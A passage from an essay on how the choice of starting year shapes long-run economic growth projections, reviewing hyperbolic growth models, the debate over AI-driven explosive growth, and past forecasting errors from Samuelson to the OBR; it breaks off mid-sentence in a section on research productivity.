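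The recent window describes the present economy, but 19 years is a short time to average something as noisy as growth. Müller and Watson's standard deviation for yearly growth was 2.4 percent. If the years are independent, an average over 19 of them has a standard error of 2.4 / √19, or about 0.55 points. The rate since 2007 is about one standard error below the rate since 1870, so the difference could reflect a real slowdown or chance. A longer window averages out more of the chance variation but includes years when the economy worked differently.

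Small differences in the growth rate matter because they compound. Over 50 years, growth of 1.7 percent a year multiplies output by about 2.3, growth of 2.0 percent by 2.7, and growth of 2.3 percent by 3.1. Rounding all three rates to "about 2 percent" hides a difference of about a third between the lowest and highest projections.

Projections of labour productivity are just as sensitive to the starting year. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for American business outside farming, output per hour has grown by about 2.1 percent a year since 1947. Starting in 1973 leaves out the quarter-century of fastest growth and lowers the rate to about 1.8 percent. Over 50 years, output per hour would multiply by 2.8 at the first rate and by 2.4 at the second.

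Japan is a more extreme case. Its output per person has grown by about 3.5 percent a year since 1950, but by only about 0.8 percent a year since 1990. Over 50 years, the first rate would make Japan 5.6 times as rich and the second 1.5 times. Both rates are accurate, but the longer period includes decades when Japan was catching up with the United States.

### Where the projection begins

American data since 1950 show how much it matters whether a projection starts from the latest observation or from the fitted line. If we simplify by assuming steady growth within each of three periods (1950 to 1973, 1973 to 2007, and 2007 to 2026), a least-squares line through the whole span has a slope of 1.98 percent, the same as the end-point rate. The two rates match because the fitted line gives less weight to both the fast years at the start and the slow years at the end, and these effects cancel.

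The line still ends too high, at about $78,500 in 2026, which is 9 percent above actual output per person. Because growth slowed, output started below the line, rose above it in the middle decades and has since fallen below it again. Extending the line gives $209,000 for 2076, while applying the same growth rate to the latest observation gives $191,000.

The 9 percent shortfall comes from fitting a straight line to a series that bends, and nothing in the data suggests that output is about to jump back up. Starting from the latest observation is therefore safer here than extending the line. Extending the line would make sense if the shortfall came from a temporary recession, and in the middle of a deep slump the latest observation would be a poor starting point.

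### A world projection from 1950 to 2100

For its baseline, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) fits a least-squares line to the logarithm of world output per person from 1950 to 2024, which gives growth of 2.07 percent a year. It then extends the fitted line, not the latest observation, to 2100, when projected output per person is 4.7 times the line's value in 2024.

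The year 1950 is a natural starting point because yearly figures for many countries are patchy before then, but it also begins the fastest quarter-century of growth on record. Starting in 1870 instead, Maddison's historical estimates imply that world output per person has grown by about 1.6 percent a year. At that rate, it would be 3.3 times as high in 2100 as in 2024.

The baseline matters because O'Neill and colleagues define five AI scenarios as departures from it. In their "modest growth" scenario, based on estimates by the economist Daron Acemoglu, AI adds 0.12 percentage points to annual growth. Starting the baseline in 1870 would change its growth rate by almost 0.5 points, about four times as much. O'Neill and colleagues also continue the 0.12-point increase after 2035, although Acemoglu's estimate covers only ten years. By 2050 the scenario is about 3 percent above the baseline,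 whereas Acemoglu estimated a total gain of about 1.25 percent.

This baseline is in some tension with the rest of the paper, which argues that growth rates in wealthy countries have been falling steadily. World growth could hold up for a while as poorer countries catch up, but a good fit since 1950 is not enough to justify assuming a constant rate until 2100.

### Curves fitted to thousands of years of data

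Some researchers start the window thousands of years earlier, which changes the shape of the projection as well as the rate. They fit total world output, or population as a stand-in for it, rather than output per person. Total output grows at roughly the sum of the growth rates of output per person and population, so these curves and the American 2 percent line measure different things.

On this timescale growth has sped up, and the usual equation makes the growth rate depend on the size of the economy:

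growth rate of Y = s × Y^B

Here Y is total output or population, and s and B are numbers estimated from the data. If B is zero, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If B is above zero, a larger economy grows faster, and the solution is

Y = (s × B × (T − t))^(−1/B)

where t is the date. As t approaches T, the term in brackets approaches zero and Y becomes infinite. To see why this happens at a finite date, take B = 1. Each doubling of Y then doubles the growth rate, so the next doubling takes half as long. If one doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 50 and the one after that 25, and the total never exceeds 200 years however many doublings there are.

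In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this curve to 2,000 years of population estimates and estimated T as Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs 2026) quotes the population scientist Joel Cohen, who says that von Foerster chose the day as a joke, because it was his birthday, and that the paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha 2026) adds that von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to check population before then. The curve fitted the 2,000 years of data well but failed within a decade of publication, when population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968. The growth rate had halved by 2020.

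Michael Kremer proposed an economic mechanism for the equation in 1993. More people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. In Kremer's basic model, population growth keeps income per person at subsistence level, so output and population rise in proportion. Roodman reports that Kremer used population estimates going back a million years and, with data up to 1960, found a B of 1.22.

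*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits two million years of world output as a few phases of ordinary exponential growth, each much faster than the last. With four phases, the average error is 1.8 percent, compared with 10 percent for an accelerating curve of von Foerster's type, which reaches infinity in 2004. The comparison somewhat favors the four-phase fit because it has eight adjustable numbers, a starting level and a growth rate for each phase.

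Hanson's own curve stays finite, but its implications are almost as strange. Hanson's preferred version has three phases that blend into one another. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and under industry the doubling time is approaching 6.3 years. If the next phase is faster by a similar factor, output will double every one to two weeks. (In an abstract of a later version of the paper, the figure is "days".) The timing depends on the assumption about what the phases have in common. One assumption puts the next transition in 1976, 1996 or 2072, and another puts it in 2067, 2075 or 2120. Hanson is extrapolating from two or three past transitions, which is very little data however many years lie between them.

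Roodman returned to a single accelerating curve and added random shocks, so that a plague or an early invention can delay or speed up later growth. His preferred version uses world output since 10,000 BCE and puts B at 0.55, which means each doubling takes 68 percent as long as the one before. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plainer account of the same work, gives 2047 as the median date for infinite output, with a 95 percent range of 2031 to 2063.

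Recent growth has been slower than this curve implies. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. If each later doubling took 68 percent as long as the one before, the next three would take 13, 9 and 6 years, and output would become infinite in about 2060.

The date also depends on the window. Starting a million years ago gives a median of 2060 if the series includes every year after 1950, and 2041 if it includes only one year in ten. The starting year has a larger effect on the estimated probability of takeoff. The model implies a 98 percent chance that humanity never takes off when it is fitted from a million years ago, but makes takeoff almost certain when it is fitted from 10,000 BCE.

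When Roodman tried the model on world output per person, it failed. The median simulated path reached infinity before 6600 BCE. Income per person was nearly flat for thousands of years and then rose within a few centuries, which a smooth curve of this kind can't reproduce. The case for accelerating growth over the very long run therefore rests mostly on total output, which until recently grew mainly because population grew.

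Roodman takes the projections of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, not as a forecast. When a version of the model lets economic activity use up natural resources, output rises steeply and then collapses to zero.

### The dispute over acceleration

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) compares two growth histories to assess whether world output could grow by more than 30 percent a year, which he calls explosive growth. American output per person has grown steadily by 2 percent a year since 1870, which counts against explosive growth, although Davidson notes that growth was less steady in England and Western Europe. World output growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, but only about five centuries to rise from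 0.3 to 3 percent. Extending that pattern gives growth of 30 percent a year within decades.

Davidson gave more weight to the steady trend for the near future, because its data are recent and better, and more weight to the long acceleration for distant dates. Based on these two trends alone, Davidson would neither expect explosive growth by 2100 nor rule it out. This approach relies less on the ancient data than forecasting a date from them would, and it is easier to defend.

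Much of the early data is guesswork. One widely used database gives population estimates an uncertainty of 25 percent either way for 1700, 75 percent for the year 1, and 100 percent for 10,000 BCE. For income, Roodman assumes $400 per person in 10,000 BCE and fills in most later dates before 1500 by tying income to population. Different methods can even give opposite trends. Maddison estimates that income per person fell slightly between the years 1 and 1000, while a method by the economist Brad De Long gives a rise of more than a fifth.

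Roodman tested the effect of such errors by shrinking or inflating all the figures, the oldest ones most, and the median date moved only to 2050 or 2043. This test addresses a bias in one direction, but not the possibility that the scholars who filled the gaps made history look smoother than it was.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) tested whether the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy (B = 1), and rejected it. Roodman replied that this is the wrong test, since any B above zero eventually leads to infinite output. His mathematics is right, but a positive B can also come from fitting one smooth curve to a history of separate jumps. If growth was slow, then jumped with farming and again with industry, larger economies will have grown faster on average even if size did not cause the faster growth. Two past jumps are also little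 help in predicting when the next will come. Holden Karnofsky relied on the accelerating pattern in earlier essays, and in *A note on historical economic growth* he calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit to it.

In *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, a review of Davidson's report, Benjamin Jones objects to the step from 3 percent annual growth to 30 because the earlier tenfold rise depends on the starting figure. If growth was once 0.3 percent, its rise to 3 percent was tenfold. If it was 0.03 percent, the rise was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. In every case, growth rose by about 3 percentage points. History contains nothing like the 27-point rise needed to reach 30 percent, a rate at which income would rise about 700-fold in 25 years.

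Davidson accepted that the ratio is sensitive to the starting year and relied on it less afterwards, but gave a counterexample to looking only at the difference between growth rates. In the example, growth had risen from 0.03 to 0.3 percent by 1600. Economists at the time who looked only at the difference would have said that growth had never risen by more than 0.3 points and dismissed 3 percent as absurd. Davidson also proposed using only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of world output, which would exclude figures close to zero.

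The counterexample shows that the difference can mislead, but Davidson chose it already knowing the outcome. The rule about doublings helps less than it seems to, because at 0.03 percent growth a year a single doubling takes 2,300 years, and only a few fit in the whole record since farming began. I find Benjamin Jones's arithmetic a hard objection to answer for anyone predicting 30 percent growth.

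 It has less force against Davidson's more limited claim, that 30 percent can't be ruled out.

The demographic transition, the shift to smaller families as countries grow richer, is the most serious objection to extending the ancient curve. The acceleration relied on a loop in which more output supported more people, who had more ideas. Davidson dates the end of that loop to about 1880, when rising output stopped leading to more children. A reader's comment on *Modeling the Human Trajectory* makes a similar point and adds that models of early growth usually stop working at some stage. Fitting Roodman's model to population instead of output delays the median date to 2175.

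Davidson agrees that the old loop has broken, and uses this to explain why growth has been steady since about 1900. The argument for explosive growth is then that AI systems could replace the missing people, with more output paying for more AI, which produces more ideas. Clancy and Besiroglu disagree on the same point in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate from 2023. Besiroglu considers acceleration something of a historical norm, held back in the twentieth century by the limits of human reproduction. Clancy replies that electricity and computers also transformed the economy without making growth accelerate. The ancient data add little to this part of the argument, because they show that growth has sped up before, but whether AI can restore the loop depends on what AI can do.

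### Choosing and testing a window

Since no single starting year is correct, a forecaster should report growth rates from several. For American output per person, periods that begin at a business-cycle peak or in an ordinary year give rates from about 1.4 to 2.1 percent. Quoting that range is more honest than quoting 1.96 percent, because the rate varies too much with the starting year to justify two decimal places.

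It also helps to choose and justify the main window before calculating the result. Anyone who tries all six starting years and then picks one can support a projection of $141,000 or $250,000 for 2076 with real data and correct arithmetic. A rule such as "from the earliest reliable peak to the latest one" removes most of that freedom.

A forecaster can then test the window on years left out of the estimate. The next table does this with the American figures used above. It gives the end-point method's projections for 2026, using data ending in 1950 or in 1973. Actual output per person was about $72,000.

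| First year of window | Projection from 1950 | Projection from 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| 1870 | $69,000 | $85,000 |
| 1929 | $100,000 | $106,000 |
| 1933 | $690,000 | $188,000 |
| 1950 | – | $108,000 |

The longest window gave the most accurate projection in both tests. Its projection from 1950 was off by only about 3 percent over 76 years. From 1973, it was 19 percent too high, and every other window was at least 46 percent too high. Because the two tests share most of their years, they are little more than one piece of evidence for long windows, but they are strong evidence against starting a window in a slump.

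Hanson and Roodman ran the same kind of test on their long-run models. Using only data up to 1900, Hanson's four-phase model projected that world output would rise 35-fold by 2000, and output actually rose 37-fold. Hanson's preferred three-phase model fits the whole record slightly better, but from the data up to 1900 it projected only a 22-fold rise, mainly because it put the full arrival of industrial growth 40 years too late.

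Roodman refitted the accelerating curve for a series of dates, using only data from before each one. The model underestimated growth during the industrial revolution, with output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 above the 90th percentile of its forecasts, and it has overestimated growth since 1990. This is a poor record for a model whose most striking forecast is for the next few decades.

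## How past extrapolations turned out

Published forecasts are a harder test than backtests like those of Hanson and Roodman. Backtests are calculated after the outcome is known, so an analyst can adjust the method to suit the result.

### Soviet output overtakes American output

In the 1961 edition of *Economics*, then the leading textbook, Paul Samuelson put Soviet output at about half the American level and growing faster, and a chart projected both into the future. Levy and Peart (2006), in *The fragility of a discipline when a model has monopoly status*, used the charts in three editions to read off when Soviet output would overtake American output. The earlier date in each pair assumes Samuelson's fastest Soviet growth and slowest American growth, and the later one assumes the fastest growth for both. The dates for the 1980 edition come from *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks* (2010),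 a post by the economist Alex Tabarrok on the blog Marginal Revolution.

| Edition | Earlier date | Later date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 1984 | 1997 | 23 to 36 |
| 1967 | 1977 | 1995 | 10 to 28 |
| 1970 | 1988 | 2005 | 18 to 35 |
| 1980 | 2002 | 2012 | 22 to 32 |

Western estimates put Soviet output at about 60 percent of America's in the late 1970s. It then stopped catching up, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without having overtaken the United States.

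An economy half the size of its rival catches up in ln(2) / d years, where d is the gap between the two growth rates. Overtaking in 23 years requires a gap of 3 percentage points, and overtaking in 36 years requires 1.9. Both of Samuelson's dates depended on a gap of this size lasting for decades. But Soviet growth fell from almost 6 percent a year in the 1950s to about 2 percent in the early 1980s, which eliminated the gap.

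Samuelson's charts included a slower Soviet path, but neither date for the Soviet economy overtaking the American one was based on it. In the 1967 edition, Samuelson conceded that the Soviet economy might have grown at the bottom of its projected range since 1960, and blamed bad weather, poor crops and a shorter working week. In 1970 he gave the same explanation and restarted the chart from that year, so the shortfall no longer showed.

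Campbell McConnell's rival textbook had a more basic problem. In 1963, McConnell put Soviet output at half the American level and Soviet growth at two to three times the American rate. The 1990 edition still put Soviet output at half the American level. If America had grown by 3 percent a year and the Soviet Union by 6, the Soviet economy would have caught up in about 1987. Readers who compared the two editions could have seen that the growth rates and the levels could not both be right.

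Samuelson and McConnell assumed that the Soviet and American economies both used their resources efficiently, so the country that invested more would grow faster. This assumption made the extrapolation look safer than it was. In *Soviet growth and American textbooks*, Levy and Peart (2011) attribute part of the error to this assumption and to a neglect of institutions. Lorie Tarshis and Robert Heilbroner, whose textbooks were further to the left, described Soviet institutions in more detail and avoided the mistake, which is evidence against political sympathy as the main explanation.

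### Japan, China and regression to the mean

Until the end of the 1980s, many people expected Japan to keep growing faster than its competitors. *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers, 2014) lists this among the great forecasting errors of the past half-century, along with Samuelson's.

Japan shows how large the error could be. The growth rates given earlier imply that its output per person grew by about 6 percent a year from 1950 to 1990. Extending that rate from 1990 to 2026 would have given an eightfold rise, and even half that rate, 3 percent, would have given almost a tripling. Output per person actually rose by about a third.

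Pritchett and Summers tested whether such disappointments are typical. Using data for up to 142 countries since 1950, they estimated how well growth in one decade predicts growth in the next:

growth next decade = a + b × growth this decade

Plain extrapolation assumes that b is 1. If b is 0, a country's past growth does not help predict its future growth. Their estimates of b for neighbouring decades lie between about 0.2 and 0.4, so on average a country keeps a fifth to two fifths of its lead in growth rate over other countries from one decade to the next. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Their equation predicts that a country that grew by 10 percent a year in the 1990s would grow by about 4.3 percent a year in the 2000s.

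Past growth explained between 6 and 13 percent of the differences in growth between countries in the following decade, and almost none over a gap of two decades. Countries keep their climate, culture and geography from one decade to the next, so if those determined growth rates, growth would persist far more than it does. Pritchett and Summers conclude that lasting national characteristics affect the level of income more than its growth.

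They applied the results to China, whose output per person had grown by 9.7 percent a year in the 2000s. The table shows their projections of total Chinese output, starting from $8.9 trillion in 2013 and assuming constant prices and exchange rates.

| Assumption | Growth in output per person | Total output in 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the 2000s continues | 9.7% | $60 trillion |
| Growth slows to 7 percent | 7.0% | $36 trillion |
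| Typical regression to the mean | 3.9% | $20 trillion |
| Growth falls to the world average | 2.0% | $14 trillion |

China's official figures imply that output per person has grown roughly 5.5 percent a year since 2013. That is about one standard error above the regression forecast of 3.9 percent, and much closer to it than to the 9.7 percent given by plain extrapolation.

Forecasters who expected a gradual slowdown have done better. In 2012 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, projected that Chinese output per person would grow 6.6 percent a year from 2011 to 2030. Pritchett and Summers criticised forecasts like this for assuming too much persistence, but so far the OECD's projection has been closer than their 3.9 percent. Their forecast runs to 2033 and may still prove more accurate if Chinese growth keeps slowing. They also found that booms last longer than slumps, with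 b at 0.44 for countries growing faster than average and 0.07 for slower ones.

Pritchett and Summers found that rapid growth in developing countries often slows suddenly and sharply, as it did in Brazil in 1980. A smooth path back to the average may therefore be a good central forecast even if almost no country follows it. Pritchett and Summers were more confident that China would slow than about why or when.

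### American productivity after 1972 and 1996

Trend changes in rich countries are smaller but still large enough to make a forecast wrong. *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth* (Gordon, 2014) divides the history of American labour productivity into four periods. The next table shows the result of extending the growth rate of each of the first three periods through the one that followed.

| Projection from | Rate extended | Actual rate | Error by end of next period |
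|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 2.36% | 1.38% to 1996 | 26% too high |
| 1996 | 1.38% | 2.54% to 2004 | 9% too low |
| 2004 | 2.54% | 1.33% to 2013 | 11% too high |

These errors are close to the worst case, because Gordon placed the boundaries between periods where growth changed. Using the average since 1891 would have reduced the second error to 3 percent and the third to 8 percent. It would not have helped in 1972, because the slowdown that followed had no precedent in that record.

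The same slowdown hardly affected the accuracy of forecasts of output per person. As more women took paid jobs, hours worked per person rose by 0.57 percent a year between 1972 and 1996, and output per person grew by 1.95 percent a year. A forecaster could therefore have been right about output per person without anticipating the rise in hours.

### Why forecasters notice a new trend late

A change of one percentage point in the trend is hard to detect because growth varies by more than that from year to year. With the postwar standard deviations given earlier (1.5 points for American TFP and 2.4 for output per person), a one-point fall takes nine years to reach two standard errors in TFP and 23 years in output per person. Both calculations assume the economist already knows the old trend and the year it changed.

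Forecasters can't wait that long, so they adjust their estimates a little each year. A simple rule for doing this is

new estimate = old estimate + k × (latest growth − old estimate)

where k is the share of each surprise that the forecaster treats as permanent. Suppose trend productivity growth falls from 2.36 to 1.38 percent, as it did after 1972, and k is 0.1. Leaving noise aside, the estimate is still 1.96 percent after five years and 1.72 percent after ten.

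With a higher k, the forecast would register the change sooner but would also overreact to ordinary recessions. If k were 0.5, one year of growth 2 percentage points below expectations would lower the expected rate by 1 point. Over 25 years, that would lower projected output by more than a fifth. The best k depends on how often the trend shifts relative to how noisy the data are, and the Kalman filter calculates it from estimates of both.

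Edge, Laubach and Williams (2007), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, compared this kind of rule with economists' published forecasts from the 1970s and 1990s and found that it described them very well. The economists revised their forecasts down gradually after the slowdown of the 1970s and up gradually during the boom of the 1990s. On this evidence, their slowness was a reasonable response to noisy data, and a forecaster today would probably be just as slow.

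The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic forecasts for the US Congress, was also late to recognise the slowdown of the 2000s. In 2014 it projected that potential output, the output the economy can sustain, would be about 7 percent lower in 2017 than it had projected in 2007. It attributed most of the revision to trends that had begun before the 2008 recession, so its 2007 projection already relied on an outdated trend.

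### Britain's missing recovery

British productivity growth slowed sharply after the financial crisis of 2008. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which makes the official forecasts for the government's budgets, repeatedly predicted that growth would recover towards its earlier rate of about 2 percent a year. *Trend setters* (2025), by the Resolution Foundation, a think tank that studies living standards, plots these forecasts against the results. Productivity kept falling short, and the OBR kept lowering its forecast. The largest single revision, in November 2017, cut predicted growth in the final year of the forecast by 0.6 percentage points.

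The OBR cut its forecast again in November 2025. Moore reports in *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast* that it expected trend productivity growth to rise from 0.7 percent in 2026 to 1.0 percent in 2030. After 15 years of predicting a recovery that did not come, the OBR had produced a forecast close to an extrapolation of the slump.

In September 2026 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) published new estimates of past hours worked, which combine several sources instead of relying on one household survey. According to the Resolution Foundation's *Revision of labour* (2026), they doubled estimated growth in output per hour between 2007 and 2019, from 0.5 to 1.0 percent a year. This moved Britain from second worst to second best in the G7 group of large rich economies.

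The growth rate also depends on the starting year here. In *Six questions and answers on the new productivity data*, Jessop (2026) measures from 2009, after the crash, and finds growth of 1.3 percent a year with the new method and 0.7 percent with the old one.

The OBR's earlier forecasts were still too high under the new estimates. A forecaster who had expected growth of 2 percent a year from 2007 to 2019 would have been wrong by 1.5 percentage points on the old estimates and 1.0 on the new ones, so about a third of the error came from measurement. The ONS lowered its estimates of hours worked but not of output, so incomes were as stagnant as previously estimated.

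But the 2025 cut now looks badly timed, because the OBR's long-run assumption is below the revised average since the crisis. Using the new series, McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles (2026) report in *Q3 2026* that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.5 percent higher than a year earlier and 8.8 percent higher than in 2019. The rise since 2019 works out at about 1.2 percent a year.

The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, left the forecast for medium-term TFP growth unchanged. The OBR called this judgement highly uncertain and said that even the historical growth rates were in doubt. It calculates that annual government borrowing could be £50 billion lower if productivity growth turned out half a percentage point higher than forecast, and could be £40 billion higher if it turned out half a point lower.

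Forecasters who wait for proof of a new trend adjust their forecasts too late, and they may finally adopt the recent growth rate just as it changes or statisticians revise it. The British record contains a long example of late adjustment and possibly a short example of adopting a rate at the wrong time.

### Kurzweil's forecast of faster growth

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil expected growth to rise above its past trend. In a January 2001 essay, Kurzweil argued that technological progress was accelerating and that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5 percent a year. That figure was for total output, which had grown by more than 5 percent in recent quarters. Reading the claim as a forecast is slightly unfair, because it was about what the economy could do, but Kurzweil also wrote that recessions were likely to be shallow and short.

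A recession began two months later, in late 2007, and was the deepest since the Great Depression. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, finds that from 2002 to 2024 growth exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004 and 2021. The first was during the housing boom, and the second was a rebound from the pandemic.

More recent data do not support the forecast. FAI noted in January 2026 that annualized quarterly growth had mostly exceeded 3.5 percent since the start of 2025. But output per person rose by only 1.8 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. For total output to have grown by 3.5 percent, the population would have had to grow by 1.7 percent, more than twice its usual rate.

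If total American output had grown by 3.5 percent a year since 2007, output per person would now be about $93,000 in 2017 prices, 30 percent above the actual figure. The population has grown by about 0.7 percent a year over that period, so output per person would have grown by about 2.8 percent a year.

Kurzweil has since acknowledged that measured productivity growth slowed after the 1990s. In his 2024 book, he explains this by arguing that GDP leaves out most of the value of free digital services. That may be true of their value to users, but the 2001 forecast was about GDP. FAI also points out that benefits outside GDP do not produce the tax revenue that faster growth was supposed to bring.

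### Gordon's forecast of slower growth

The productivity economist Gordon, by contrast, expected growth to slow. In a 2012 paper and its 2014 sequel, he forecast that American output per person would grow by only 0.9 percent a year for 25 to 40 years after 2007, down from 2 percent a year between 1891 and 2007.

Gordon based most of his forecast on two estimates, that labour productivity would grow by 1.3 percent a year and that hours worked per person would fall by about 0.4 percent a year as the baby boomers retired and more young and middle-aged adults left the workforce. He also expected education to stop improving as it had in the twentieth century. Rising inequality and higher taxes to pay for government debt would leave the disposable income of the bottom 99 percent growing by 0.2 percent a year.

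Gordon assumed that innovation would continue at its pace since 1972 rather than slow further. His forecast is therefore itself partly an extrapolation from a shorter period, with explicit adjustments for factors that the past trend did not include.

The next table compares both paths with the current figure. Both paths start from output per person of $55,500 in 2007, and all amounts are in 2017 prices.

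| Path from 2007 | Yearly growth | Output per person in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon's forecast | 0.9% | $65,800 |
| Actual | 1.4% | $71,800 |
| Old trend | 2.0% | $80,900 |

After 19 years, actual output per person is slightly closer to Gordon's path than to the old trend. It is 9 percent above his path, and the old trend is 13 percent above actual output.

The extrapolation is much more accurate when it starts from 2013, the year before the sequel came out. Output per person that year was only 1.1 percent above its 2007 level, but it has grown by about 1.9 percent a year since then. Applying the 2 percent rate to the 2013 level would have given a forecast for 2026 within about 1 percent of the actual level.

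That success is partly due to timing. The economy was still recovering in 2013, and Gordon warned that actual output could grow by 3 percent or more for several years without contradicting his forecast, which was about potential output. Measuring from 2007 is a fairer test of his forecast, but anyone who read the paper in 2014 and expected slow growth from then on would have been wrong.

His 40-year forecast runs to 2047, and it will hold only if growth slows sharply. His path reaches about $69,400 in 2032, which is less than output per person today. Output per person would match the path in 2047 if it grew about 0.5 percent a year from now on. Returning to the old trend line by then would take growth of about 2.6 percent a year, so the most likely result is somewhere between the two.

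### Where plain extrapolation worked

Some simple projections have been accurate over very long periods. Pritchett and Summers give the example of Denmark, where output per person grew by 1.90 percent a year from 1890 to 1916. Extending that rate for 94 years gives $23,212 for 2010, in 1990 international dollars. The actual figure was $23,513, so the projection was off by just over 1 percent, despite two world wars and the Depression.

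For American output per person, the longest window tested earlier was nearly as accurate for projections from 1950 but much less accurate for those from 1973. Philippon's exponential projection of total factor productivity from 1983 was also much too high, so the method's accuracy depends on the starting date and the measure as well as the country.

These examples are not a random sample. People know about the American line because it stayed steady, and they use the United States as an example because it became the leading economy. Pritchett and Summers credit the economist Brad De Long with a version of this objection. A country counts as a leader today because it kept growing, so finding that today's leaders grew steadily is partly circular.

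The sample leaves out countries that looked promising but then fell far behind, such as Argentina. In 1890 Argentina's output per person was about the same as in France or Germany and much higher than in Italy, Norway or Sweden, so an economist choosing promising countries at the time could reasonably have included it. An economist choosing the richest major economy in 1870 would have chosen Britain, not the United States. A fair test has to include every country that would have been chosen using only what was known when the forecast began.

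The steady countries also had growth rates close to the long-run average. Pritchett and Summers put that average at about 2 percent a year across countries, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. For Denmark or the United States, extending the country's own trend and assuming a return to the average give almost the same forecast, so the success of those forecasts can't show which method works.

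The two methods give different forecasts for Japan in 1990 and China in 2010, because both countries had been growing much faster than average. Extending their recent growth rates produced badly wrong forecasts. The American record therefore supports 2 percent as a starting assumption for a rich country more than it supports extending a country's recent growth rate.

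## Why growth stayed steady, and what a steady trend hides

Whether 2 percent is a good assumption for the next 50 years depends on what kept growth at that rate for the last 150. The most influential explanation starts from an unusual property of ideas.

### From ideas to output per person

Most goods, such as a computer or an hour of a surgeon's time, are rival, which means that while one person is using them, nobody else can. Ideas are nonrival, so any number of people can use the same one at once. A million workers need a million computers, but they can all use a spreadsheet program that someone wrote once. The economist Paul Romer built a theory of growth on this difference in 1990 and later won the Nobel Prize for it.

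Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, explains the consequence with a factory. A firm can double its output by building a second factory with the same number of machines and workers, reusing the same design. If it also improves the design, output more than doubles. Output per person therefore depends on the number of machines per person, but on the total stock of ideas. Since people produce ideas, output per person also depends on how many people look for them.

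Semi-endogenous growth theory expresses this in two equations, shown here in a slightly simplified form:

y = A × (1 − s)

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

Here y is output per person, A is the stock of ideas, s is the share of people who do research instead of making goods, and R is the number of researchers. If λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the growth they produce. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 3 and A doubles, the same researchers produce an eighth as much growth.

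For A to grow at a constant rate, the right-hand side of the idea equation has to stay constant. R^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of R, while A^(−β) shrinks at β times the growth rate of A. The two cancel out when

growth rate of A = (λ / β) × growth rate of R

The share of people doing research cannot rise for ever, so in the long run R grows only as fast as the population, at a rate n. With s constant, output per person grows as fast as A, which gives

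long-run growth of output per person = (λ / β) × n

If λ is 1, β is 3 and the population grows by 1 percent a year, long-run growth is only a third of a percent a year. The theory is called "semi-endogenous" because research inside the model produces the growth, but population growth from outside it sets the long-run rate.

In a rival family of models, β is zero, so a constant number of researchers produces a constant growth rate, and a permanent research subsidy raises that rate permanently. Philippon's additive growth is another special case, which results from a β of 1 and a constant number of researchers, or from a higher β and a growing number of researchers.

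The population that matters for growth is the combined population of all the countries that produce ideas. Luxembourg's growth does not depend on the number of people in Luxembourg, because its firms use ideas from everywhere. Better training also cannot replace a growing number of researchers indefinitely. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5 percent more productive, 20 years make a large difference, but the gains stop once every researcher has had 20 years.

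### Where American growth since 1950 came from

If the United States had already reached the long run, population growth would account for all of its growth. Fernald and Jones found that it accounted for 21 percent of growth in output per hour from 1950 to 2007. Jones's rougher 2022 calculation, for output per person, also includes the effects of people entering paid work and of a better match between people and jobs. The table gives both results in percentage points of growth a year.

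| Source of growth | Output per hour, 1950–2007 | Output per person since the 1950s |
|---|---|---|
| Capital relative to output | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Education and other labour quality | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Larger share of people in work | – | 0.2 |
| Better allocation of talent | – | 0.3 |
| Larger share of people doing research | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Population growth | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The entries for research and population come from the long-run equation. Jones assumes that λ / β is one third and that the labour force grows by 1 percent a year, so population growth supplies a third of the 1 percentage point that comes from ideas. The other two thirds of a point come from the rising share of people doing research, which must therefore have grown by 2 percent a year.

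That split is less certain than it looks in the table. Jones has to estimate two unknowns, λ / β and the true growth of research, from one number, the 1 point from ideas. Official figures probably undercount research, since they usually leave out the work of starting a new kind of firm. The 0.3 points for talent come from a study of falling discrimination against women and Black Americans, but another study found that American manufacturing had become less efficient at allocating its resources. Even if λ / β were 1, three times Jones's value, population growth of 1 percent would explain only half of the 2 percent.

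The other sources of growth have limits. Average schooling rose from 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, and each extra year raised output per worker by about 5 percent, but graduation rates have levelled off since the 1990s. The share of Americans in work rose from about 55 to 62 percent after 1950, and it cannot exceed 100 percent.

Research has more room to expand. Jones (2023) reports that investment in research, software and creative works rose from about 1 percent of American GDP in the 1930s to more than 6 percent recently, so the share grew by about 2 percent a year. At that pace, it would reach 12 percent in 35 years and 100 percent in about 140. This source of growth is therefore temporary, but it could last beyond the period most forecasts cover.

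### The rising cost of growth

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much growth a given amount of research produces. They defined research productivity as

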